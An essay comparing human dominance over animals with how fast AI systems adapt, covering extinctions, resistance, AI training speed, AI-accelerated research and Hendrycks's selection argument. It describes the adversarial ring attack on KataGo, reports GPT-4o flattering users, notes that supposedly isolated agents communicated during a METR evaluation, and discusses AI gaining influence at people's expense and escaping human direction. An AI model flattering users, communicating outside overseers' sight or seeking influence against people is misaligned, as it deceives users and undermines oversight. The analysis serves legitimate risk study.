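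### Four explanations

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), makes a strong case for individual intelligence. Other species protect themselves with fixed defences such as armour, speed and poison, and people get round these by reasoning about cause and effect. Pinker gives the example of an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters lit a smoky fire at one entrance to a burrow, saw where else the smoke came out, and sealed those entrances. After the group had dug several holes in the wrong places, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. The hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

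Among other animals, though, the cleverer species does not reliably dominate. The opening post of an online forum discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, gives the example of chimpanzees, which quite often die in encounters with lions and leopards.

A second explanation is that humans crossed a threshold when they acquired language and cumulative culture. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue against Pinker that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island in the Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Franklin's crew had an extensive library and two years to learn to live off the land, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04. He learned from the Netsilik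 how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived.

The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed while Amundsen had six, and lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's crew. But even a smaller, healthier party would have been very unlikely to invent the snow house, the seal-oil lamp and the Inuit harpoon before it starved.

Large-scale cooperation is a third possible explanation. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that hunter-gatherers' social life made cumulative culture possible. People lived and worked with unrelated individuals and often moved between camps, and abilities such as teaching and accurate copying evolved in that setting. On this view, a poacher has power over a gorilla because strangers mined the metal, made the rifle and built the road. A commenter in the forum discussion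 notes that ants also cooperate in huge numbers. Ants don't invent technology such as rifles, so cooperation can't be enough by itself.

The fourth explanation is adaptation speed. In its strongest form, the explanation is that humans change their methods faster than animals can evolve defences, so animals are always adapting to methods humans have already replaced.

Reasoning, culture and cooperation may have helped humans dominate animals by speeding up adaptation. Pinker writes that humans develop their attacks "in real time", while other organisms can defend themselves "only in evolutionary time". Reasoning helps people produce new responses quickly, culture lets each generation build on the last, and cooperation helps people spread what works. If adaptation speed is how they helped, then intelligence and speed are not competing explanations of human dominance.

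Only the speed hypothesis claims that the ratio of human to animal response times decided the outcome. Its main competitors are therefore explanations based on the range of responses available to animals and the capability humans had already accumulated. If animals had no effective response to find, or if humans arrived so well equipped that the first encounter was decisive, the ratio would have made little difference.

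### Which large animals died out

Unusually many large animal species went extinct over roughly the last 50,000 years, as modern humans spread around the world. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) counts 177 mammal species of at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago.

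| Continent | Large mammal species lost | Human relatives there before *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Yes, from the beginning |
| Europe | 19 | Yes |
| Asia | 38 | Yes |
| Australasia | 26 | No |
| North America | 43 | No |
| South America | 62 | No |

The rows add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from several continents. The continents also started with different numbers of species, so the share lost is a better guide than the number lost. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, while California lost 53% and Uruguay 78%. The history of humans and their relatives in each region accounted for 64% of the variation between countries, compared with 20% for the best model based on climate alone.

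A newer study of fossil sites on six continents found a similar pattern. Fran Molloy (2025) reports in *How humans reshaped the animal world* that losses were worst where humans and the local animals had the least shared history.

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), which analyses 360 articles, describes scientific opinion on the cause of the extinctions as deeply divided. In a 2018 survey, ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists largely thought the question was unresolved. Svenning is one of Sandom's co-authors, so the two ecological studies above are not independent.

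Even so, climate does not explain the pattern well. Svenning and colleagues point out that earlier ice ages were at least as severe but did not wipe out large animals so selectively. Australia has been the most disputed case, and *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* compares 659 dated fossils with climate records and rejects climate as the main driver there. Humans probably caused most of the losses, with climate contributing in Eurasia, the only region where Sandom and colleagues found a link between climate and the extinctions.

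### What the extinctions imply about speed

The speed hypothesis works best for Africa. Human ancestors there became better hunters over perhaps two million years, which may have been slow enough for elephants and antelopes to adapt. Animals in Australia and the Americas first met humans who were already skilled hunters. American ground sloths therefore faced, more or less at once, an increase in danger that had been spread over a hundred thousand generations in Africa.

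However, nobody knows how the African animals adapted. Svenning and colleagues suggest that the animals became smaller and bred faster, as hunted populations do today. They also describe two explanations for the animals' survival that involve no adaptation by the survivors. The most vulnerable African species may have died out much earlier, leaving only those that could already cope. The largest tortoises, for instance, disappeared from Africa first, then from mainland Eurasia, and much later from Australia, the Americas and many islands. Diseases that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept human numbers lower in Africa.

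Hunting could have wiped out many large animals because they bred slowly, whether or not humans adapted faster. Suppose a population can grow by 3% a year and hunters kill 4% a year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year, falling from 10,000 animals to 100 in about 460 years, even if the hunters use the same spears throughout. A population of small animals that can grow by 50% a year would easily replace the same losses.

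Slow breeders also tend to evolve slowly, so the greater losses among the biggest animals fit both explanations equally well. But slow breeding alone can't explain why Africa kept its elephants and rhinos, since they breed slowly there too.

The time that animals had to adapt is more informative. New Zealand's moas, which were giant flightless birds, disappeared about 600 years ago, within roughly two centuries of people's arrival. With generations of about ten years, they had around 20 generations. At 3% of a standard deviation per generation, roughly the fastest change that simulated populations could sustain, that allows

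20 × 0.03 = 0.6 standard deviations.

The Australian animals had far longer. By the fossil estimate, they disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. With ten-year generations again, that allows

1,350 × 0.03 ≈ 40 standard deviations.

No real trait would change that much, but the figure shows that many Australian species had ample time to become warier or breed earlier, if that would have saved them. The moas seem to have adapted too slowly, while the Australian animals seem more likely to have had no adequate defense, or to have lost slightly more animals each year than they could replace. However, the estimate is for the whole continent, and the overlap was shorter in some regions. Hunting may also have been light for thousands of years and then increased quickly as the human population grew.

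Human numbers and culture also help explain why the worst losses came so late. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier kinds of humans were capable hunters of very large animals, yet only modern humans caused severe extinctions over wide areas. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, so brain size can't explain the difference. Svenning and colleagues suggest denser populations and cultural change instead. Both would have helped people adapt faster, but denser populations would also have meant more hunters in each area, and the fossils don't show whether faster adaptation or the number of hunters mattered more.

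### Opponents that adapt faster than humans

Bacteria and insects are a harder test for the speed hypothesis because some of them adapt to human attacks within a few years without anything like human intelligence. Scientific American's *The Garden of Our Neglect* describes this harmful evolution as an unintended result of tools that helped humans survive, including antibiotics and pesticides. Doctors and farmers have recorded how long resistance took to appear.

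| Organism | Drug or poison | Widespread use began | First report of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Penicillin | Early 1940s | 1942 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Methicillin | About 1960 | 1961 |
| Enterococci (gut bacteria) | Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 |
| Houseflies | DDT | Mid-1940s | 1946 |
| Colorado potato beetles on Long Island | DDT | 1945 | 1952 |
| Colorado potato beetles on Long Island | Endrin | 1957 | 1958 |

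The steps of an adaptation cycle that follow a first report can also be quick. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14% of staphylococcus infections resisted penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Bacteria can adapt even faster in the laboratory. In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues let *E. coli* spread across a giant dish with bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. In under two weeks, the bacteria evolved to grow in a dose about a thousand times higher than the one that had stopped their ancestors.

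Bacteria adapt this quickly largely because their generations are short. They can also pass genes to neighbours that are not their offspring, so a useful gene can spread somewhat as an idea does. Some resistance genes existed before doctors used antibiotics, because moulds and soil bacteria have made these substances for a very long time.

Developing a new antibiotic usually takes more than ten years. If humans need ten years and bacteria need two, humans' relative adaptation speed is only 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. In the turn-taking model, humans would be ahead for

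2 ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 17%

of the time. Resistant infections do kill on a large scale, directly causing an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But doctors can still cure most bacterial infections, which is a much better position than 17% suggests.

One reason is that the bacteria have a narrow range of responses. A mutation can help a bacterium destroy a drug, pump it out or change the part that the drug attacks, but it can't stop people from making drugs or washing their hands. Bacteria also can't evolve in preparation for a drug that doctors have not yet used, and they can't easily evolve a defence that needs several mutations if the first few are useless on their own. The bacterium that causes syphilis still has no resistance to penicillin after about 80 years of treatment.

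Smallpox shows how far range can make up for slow adaptation. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980, 184 years later. If the virus passed from one person to the next about every two weeks, it went through nearly 5,000 rounds of infection in that time, yet it never evolved a way around the vaccine.

Fast adaptation seems to help bacteria and insects survive, but not gain control. This comparison has a weakness, because bacteria have no plans for humans and so may not be failing at anything. They can also transform the world without planning to. Klotz points out that cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made all later oxygen-breathing life possible. But humans decide what happens to gorillas in a stronger sense, because they can compare possible futures for a forest and choose one, which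 bacteria can't do however fast they adapt.

### Three hundred thousand years with little power

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so humans lived without farms for about 96% of their history. In a passage quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Scientific American compares humans during most of that time to crows, which poke sticks into promising holes.

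Both descriptions go too far. Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Another commenter in the forum discussion adds that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking, grinding and other techniques they had to learn from each other. Still, early humans had far less power over apes than humans have today, and their brains can't explain the difference.

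If brains stayed roughly the same while human power grew enormously, individual intelligence is at most a precondition for that power. The other three explanations are harder to separate, because knowledge accumulated over this period while the pace of change also rose. At the growth rate Robin Hanson estimated for hunter-gatherers, output takes 300,000 years to multiply by about 2.5. At the industrial rate, it takes about eight years.

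Early humans were weak when they were also slow to adapt, which fits the speed hypothesis. It would also fit if accumulated knowledge, rather than speed, were the source of human power, because knowledge and speed each increase the other. For example, writing lets people learn from more of the past, and metal lets them test more designs.

A society that makes one useful invention a year for a thousand years ends up with as many as a society that makes a hundred a year for ten years. A gorilla would be in the same danger from either society's hunters, although the second society adapted a hundred times faster. The difference in speed would matter only if the gorillas found a defense and the hunters had to change their methods.

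Slow-breeding land animals seldom develop defenses that force people to change their methods. A wire snare set in a forest today works much as it did decades ago, and poachers have had little reason to improve it. Sperm whales did learn to evade rowing boats, but in most encounters with gorillas, people prevail through capabilities they already have. Speed of adaptation mattered earlier, because people had to build up those capabilities before gorillas could evolve in response.

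### Vinding's argument that the step cannot be repeated

If humans became powerful by crossing a threshold, the gorilla comparison may not apply to AI. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that humans have two things chimpanzees lack, which are symbolic language, with which they can build sciences, and technology that each generation improves. Each was a step from zero to one, and nobody can take either step a second time. A future intelligence could predict the planets' movements slightly better than astronomers do, but that would be a small gain compared with going from no physics to physics.

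Vinding also places the leap later than most people do, between early humans and modern ones, and attributes it to thousands of years of culture. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics if anyone had been able to teach them. On this view, a better brain in a single machine would not necessarily produce a similar leap.

Vinding uses chess ratings to show that human ability already covers a wide range. A beginner scores about 300 and the best human player has reached 2,882, while perfect play might score around 3,600. The gap between the best human and perfect play is thus much smaller than the gap between a beginner and the best human. But by Vinding's own figures, a player 700 points behind would win only about 1.5% of the time, so someone who understands every rule and is most of the way to perfect play can still lose almost every game to a perfect player.

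A commenter in the forum discussion accepts the threshold, agreeing that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and concludes that between AI and humans "the only remaining distinction is one of speed", which favors the speed hypothesis. The commenter suggests that AI systems might accumulate their own culture faster than people do, and asks how much faster. The commenter also claims that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence. The argument about speed doesn't depend on this claim, which few researchers would accept. Even Boyd and colleagues, who give culture most of the credit, think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning.

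Another commenter illustrates how much difference speed alone could make by describing a person who wakes for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After twelve waking days, a year of news, price changes and new laws would have gone by. The person would understand each change once someone explained it, but would always be reacting to the previous month. The commenter admits that the comparison works only if most of the world runs at the faster pace.

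The threshold may also be less sharp than Vinding suggests. Bighorn sheep seem to add to their knowledge of migration over generations, and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes how human ancestors' ways of passing on culture became more complex over 3.3 million years. A gradual change can still look like a step from zero to one. In Henrich's model, skills start to accumulate once a population passes its break-even size. Humans may be the only species to have passed that point, but they could still accumulate skills far less effectively than is possible, because their teaching is slow and much is lost between teacher and student.

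Vinding's argument is strongest against the idea that AI would be as incomprehensible to people as politics is to chimpanzees. It is weaker against the claim that AI could gain control, because people could understand an AI and still respond too slowly.

### Pope's bottleneck argument

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that culture made humans adapt much faster, but denies that this is evidence about AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

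Pope explains the human explosion by a bottleneck, which is that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Suppose culture saves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

By one estimate, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Animals already learned during their lifetimes, and humans found a way to pass some of what they learned on to later generations.

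The estimate is only illustrative because it counts learning steps, and most of what a person learns in a day is of no use to anyone else. Perreault found that technology changes only about six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years, but his measurements miss many useful inventions. The true advantage may lie anywhere between the two figures.

Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models for a lifetime each, deleting them and keeping only a slight change to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but Pope thinks reusing the earlier work would help fairly little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. AI training therefore doesn't waste a huge amount of learning that a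 single change could suddenly make usable.

One answer is that AI systems lose what they learn at a different stage. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so an AI agent that discovers a better way to do a task may lose that discovery when the task ends. Many copies could each make and lose the same discovery. This seems similar to animals dying without passing on what they learned, though the size of the loss depends on how AI systems share what they learn.

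Pope's argument is also about sudden jumps, whereas the speed hypothesis is about the ratio of response times. AI could reach a high ratio through years of steady improvement. Pope thinks fast progress could still come from AI systems speeding up AI research, or from their running experiments and training on the results, as people do in science. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study as they happen.

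Pope's account supports the speed hypothesis in the human–animal case. It attributes the human advantage to the steps of the adaptation cycle that come after producing a good response. Cockatoos and sheep can produce good responses too, but humans keep and build on far more of theirs.

### How much speed explains

Humans' relative adaptation speed depends on both their own response time and that of animals, but the human response time has mattered more. Humans who adapted as slowly as gorillas would have no rifles, roads or logging companies, so a short human response time was essential to human power. Shortening the animals' response time would have changed much less. Gorillas that evolved a hundred times faster might become wary of snares in several years instead of several centuries, which could save many of them, but they still could not stop people from clearing the forest.

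Slow adaptation was probably decisive for some animals, such as the moas, which had at most a couple of dozen generations to adapt and might have survived with more. It looks less important for the Australian animals, and it can't explain why bacteria don't control humans, since bacteria often adapt faster. In those cases, a narrow range of responses, slow breeding or both fit the evidence better.

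Speed of adaptation explains much of how humans got ahead of animals, but less of why animals stayed behind. Humans adapt quickly because of intelligence, culture and cooperation, which also gave them a range of responses that no animal has. The animal record contains no case of a species that adapts quickly but has a narrow range of responses taking control of one that adapts slowly but has a wide range.

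## How AI systems adapt and how long each way takes

An AI system can change its behaviour within seconds when someone gives it new information, but its developer needs months to replace it with a better model. Few systems today can change both quickly and permanently. The quickest changes usually disappear when a task ends, and lasting ones depend on computer chips, tests and decisions by people.

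### From new information to a new model

Suppose an AI agent books train tickets for the staff of a large company, and its usual steps stop working because the railway has redesigned its website. The agent's behaviour could change in four ways. The times in the table are rough because companies seldom publish them.

| Way of changing | What goes in | What changes | What lasts | Typical time | Main bottleneck |
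|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information within a task | Instructions, documents, error messages | What the model does next | Nothing, once the task ends | Seconds to hours | How much the model can take in and use at once |
| Notes and memory | Text that an agent or a person saves | What later tasks start with | The notes, until someone deletes them | Minutes | Choosing what to save and finding it again |
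| Further training | Examples, or tasks with scores | The weights | The new weights, in every copy | Under a minute for a tiny update, months for a big one | Good examples or scores, and tests for side effects |
| A new model | New data and designs, and a full training run | The whole model | The model, until the next one | Months | Chips, experiments and researchers' time |

Within a task, the agent reads the error message, looks around the new site and tries again. It may succeed in under a minute. But its weights don't change, so it will make the same wrong start next time, as will every other agent that runs on the same model. If the company makes a thousand bookings that day, its agents may have to work out the new site a thousand times.

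The agent also needs some sign that something is wrong, such as an error message. If the new site accepts the old steps but sells second-class seats instead of first-class ones, the agent may keep making the mistake until a traveller complains.

Agents can share some of what they learn by writing notes. If a booking site moves its date field, the first agent to find it can save a note saying where it is, and the others can read the note before they start. But agents have to judge what is worth saving and find it again among thousands of other notes, and a wrong note spreads as easily as a right one. Notes are also better for passing on facts than skills.

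Developers can change a model's behavior for all users at once by editing the standing instructions that every copy reads first. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this after it finished rolling out an update to its model GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff had concluded that the new version flattered users too much, and they changed the standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Staff took longer to notice the problem than to carry out either remedy. Restoring the previous version was quick partly because its weights still existed, and training a corrected version would have taken longer.

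Further training changes a model's weights. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training at Anthropic, the AI company where he is chief science officer. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

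A developer can do more reinforcement learning without repeating the pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had almost the same *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of test results. Anthropic released them between June 2024 and February 2025, so the ten-point gain took eight months.

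OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released about eleven months apart, differ even more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but nobody can score a ten-year business plan that quickly. Further training can also spoil behaviour that was fine before, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so developers have to test much more than the skill they meant to improve.

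Developing a new model is usually the slowest way for an AI system to adapt. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI recently published figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. That is about one every four months, but each model may take longer to develop because a company can work on several at once.

New models also need a lot of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

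### Models that keep learning in use

Some researchers want a model to update its weights while people are using it, so that it retains what it learns quickly. In 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari built a system called SEAL that does this on a small scale. The model reads a passage, writes study notes and then trains on them. Without seeing the passages again, it answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone.

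Each round of training and testing took less than a minute. But as the model trained on new passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it is a major reason developers don't train models continuously.

A method that Mert Yuksekgonul, Yu Sun and colleagues published in January 2026 avoids this difficulty by seeking only one excellent solution to a single hard problem. The model keeps training on the problem while it tries to solve it, which costs a few hundred dollars per problem. Some of the programs it wrote for graphics chips ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. The researchers did not try to make the model better at other problems, so the solution is the main thing that lasts.

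A model that kept learning while in use would also be harder to test. Developers test a model before they release it, and a model that changed every day would soon differ from the one they had tested.

### Copying and sharing

Once a developer has trained a lesson into a model's weights, every copy of those weights has it. Humans can't copy what they've learned into each other, so a surgeon who masters a new operation has to teach it to other surgeons, and each of them needs practice.

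Suppose that a skill takes a month to teach, and that everyone who has it teaches one new person a month. The number of people with the skill doubles every month, so it takes 20 months to go from one person to a million. Now suppose that a model's weights fill a terabyte, and that a computer can send them to another in 13 minutes. Twenty doublings then take

20 × 13 = 260 minutes,

or a little over four hours. Someone must still build, power and pay for the million computers. The calculation also applies only to copies of one model, and a rival company's model gains nothing from it.

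Copies of an AI system also share its faults, so a trick that works against one will probably work against the rest until the developer changes the weights or adds some other protection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares variety among AI systems to farmers' practice of planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. Identical copies lack this protection, like a field planted with one kind of seed.

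Agents can also share discoveries without changing their weights. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites the tools and instructions around a fixed model. It archives earlier versions, and a new version can start from any of them. Over 80 rounds, its score on a software repair test rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. When the system could build only on its latest version, it improved much less.

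Each new version of the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single earlier one, so useful discoveries in different branches may never be combined. Group-Evolving Agents, a system presented by Zhaotian Weng and colleagues in 2026, lets a group of agents pool their experience before producing the next group. It solved 71% of the problems on the same kind of test, compared with about 57% for the best earlier self-improving system. Both results come from programming, where tests can quickly show which discoveries are worth sharing.

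AI agents may share information when nobody wants them to. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other during an evaluation.

### Fast thinking and slow adaptation

Thinking speed is how quickly a model gets from a question to an answer. It can shorten one step of the adaptation cycle, but a model with fixed weights may think fast and still repeat the same mistake in every task.

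KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. It is stronger than any human professional. In 2022 and 2023, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

The attacker won by exploiting the fact that KataGo evaluates rings of stones poorly. It lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

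Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. A professional would probably have become suspicious after the first few defeats, but KataGo could not learn from them because losing a game does not change its weights. Letting KataGo examine many more moves before each turn made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

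KataGo's developers changed its weights by adding positions from these attacks to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, mostly with new forms of the ring strategy.

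KataGo considers thousands of positions in seconds, but a team of people needed months to adapt it. An agent built on a language model has an advantage because someone can warn it about a trap with a single sentence. The warning works only if the agent also recognises the trap in slightly different forms, and KataGo's defences failed against such variations.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

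Developing new models is slow, but it has become faster, partly because AI systems now do a lot of the research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring the change, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

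The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of test results. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

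The bottlenecks matter a great deal for how fast the cycle could become. METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

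METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

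speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and making them improve three times as fast takes nine times as much. Later ideas are also harder to find, so Cotra estimates a speed-up in labour of about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

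Speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole by much less, so a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning but gives a lower estimate. AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, it estimates, but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one of several inputs.

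Some of the speed-up may come from more chips for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but the computing power for testing ideas may still have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

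If a company doubles both its labour and its computing power, the extra labour multiplies progress by about 1.46 and the extra computing power by about 1.37, which doubles progress overall. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more research computing power as AI made its researchers more productive. After accounting for growth in computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the cause, since by his account the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful.

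Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the progress in Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that set new records. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits algorithms with much of the recent progress, but stresses that computing power remains an important basis for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Research can require a lot of computing power even if training a single model doesn't, because a team may run many experiments to discover how to train that model with less computation.

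Progress also looks faster by some measures than by others. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's pretraining loss, in the units the company published, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Radar Digital adds that improvement on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much.

Doubling the rate of improvement also doesn't halve response time. The developer of a model that improves twice as fast may still need two days to notice that it flatters people. Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

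### Whether AI populations evolve faster than humans

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems much faster than it shapes humans. Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread, and AI systems seem to have all three. Companies use different models, developers reuse code and data from old models in new ones, and customers abandon products that work badly.

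Web browsers have already gone through a similar process. Their developers fix faults weekly and make larger changes every year. Internet Explorer fell behind, users left it, and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks expects AI generations to become extremely short. A human generation takes decades, but several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. He fears that this process will favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense, because companies and armies under pressure from rivals will choose whatever works best. He calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they have intentions.

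AI generations lasting minutes are still far from current practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about four hours per round, and it changed only the software around a model. Hendrycks imagines far more generations than developers produce now, but a developer that makes a new model every four months would still produce 75 in one human generation of 25 years.

One objection is that humans run this selection by choosing what a model trains on, paying for the chips and deciding which version to release. The process therefore looks more like breeding than natural selection. Laboratory breeders have made fruit flies change many times faster than most wild animals could sustain, without the flies gaining any power over them.

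Hendrycks rejects this objection because people who run a selection process don't necessarily get the result they want. For example, hunters who wanted long horns probably helped make the horns of Ram Mountain's bighorn sheep shorter. Similarly, a developer who keeps the versions of an AI system that users like best may end up with one that flatters them. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competition that drives the process, but this would depend on human institutions, which often change slowly.

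The objection is stronger while people do the most important parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it soon might. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. If AI systems took over choosing the training methods and tests, people would still own the chips but would no longer direct how AI adapts, as breeders do with animals.

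## Human and AI response times compared

Human response times range from seconds to decades, so whether AI systems adapt faster than people depends on the task. OpenAI can stop one of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, but governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start drafting rules. AI systems have the clearest lead where people must first reach an agreement, and a much smaller one where both people and AI systems must wait for an experiment or a factory. Humans also have an advantage that gorillas never had, because they can use AI to speed up their own responses.

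### Five human responses

The halt time comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 summarises that document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the dates for two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The Science Diplomat reported on the weapons talks in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The vaccine and EU dates are public record.

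| Task | Start and finish | Time | What took the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running model | Halt order to end of the model's output | Up to 35 seconds | Passing the order to the computers | 日本時事新聞 |
| Fixing a software flaw (PHP) | Report on 11 August 2026 to public fix on 21 October | 71 days | Preparing a safe fix and coordinating its release | The PHP Foundation |
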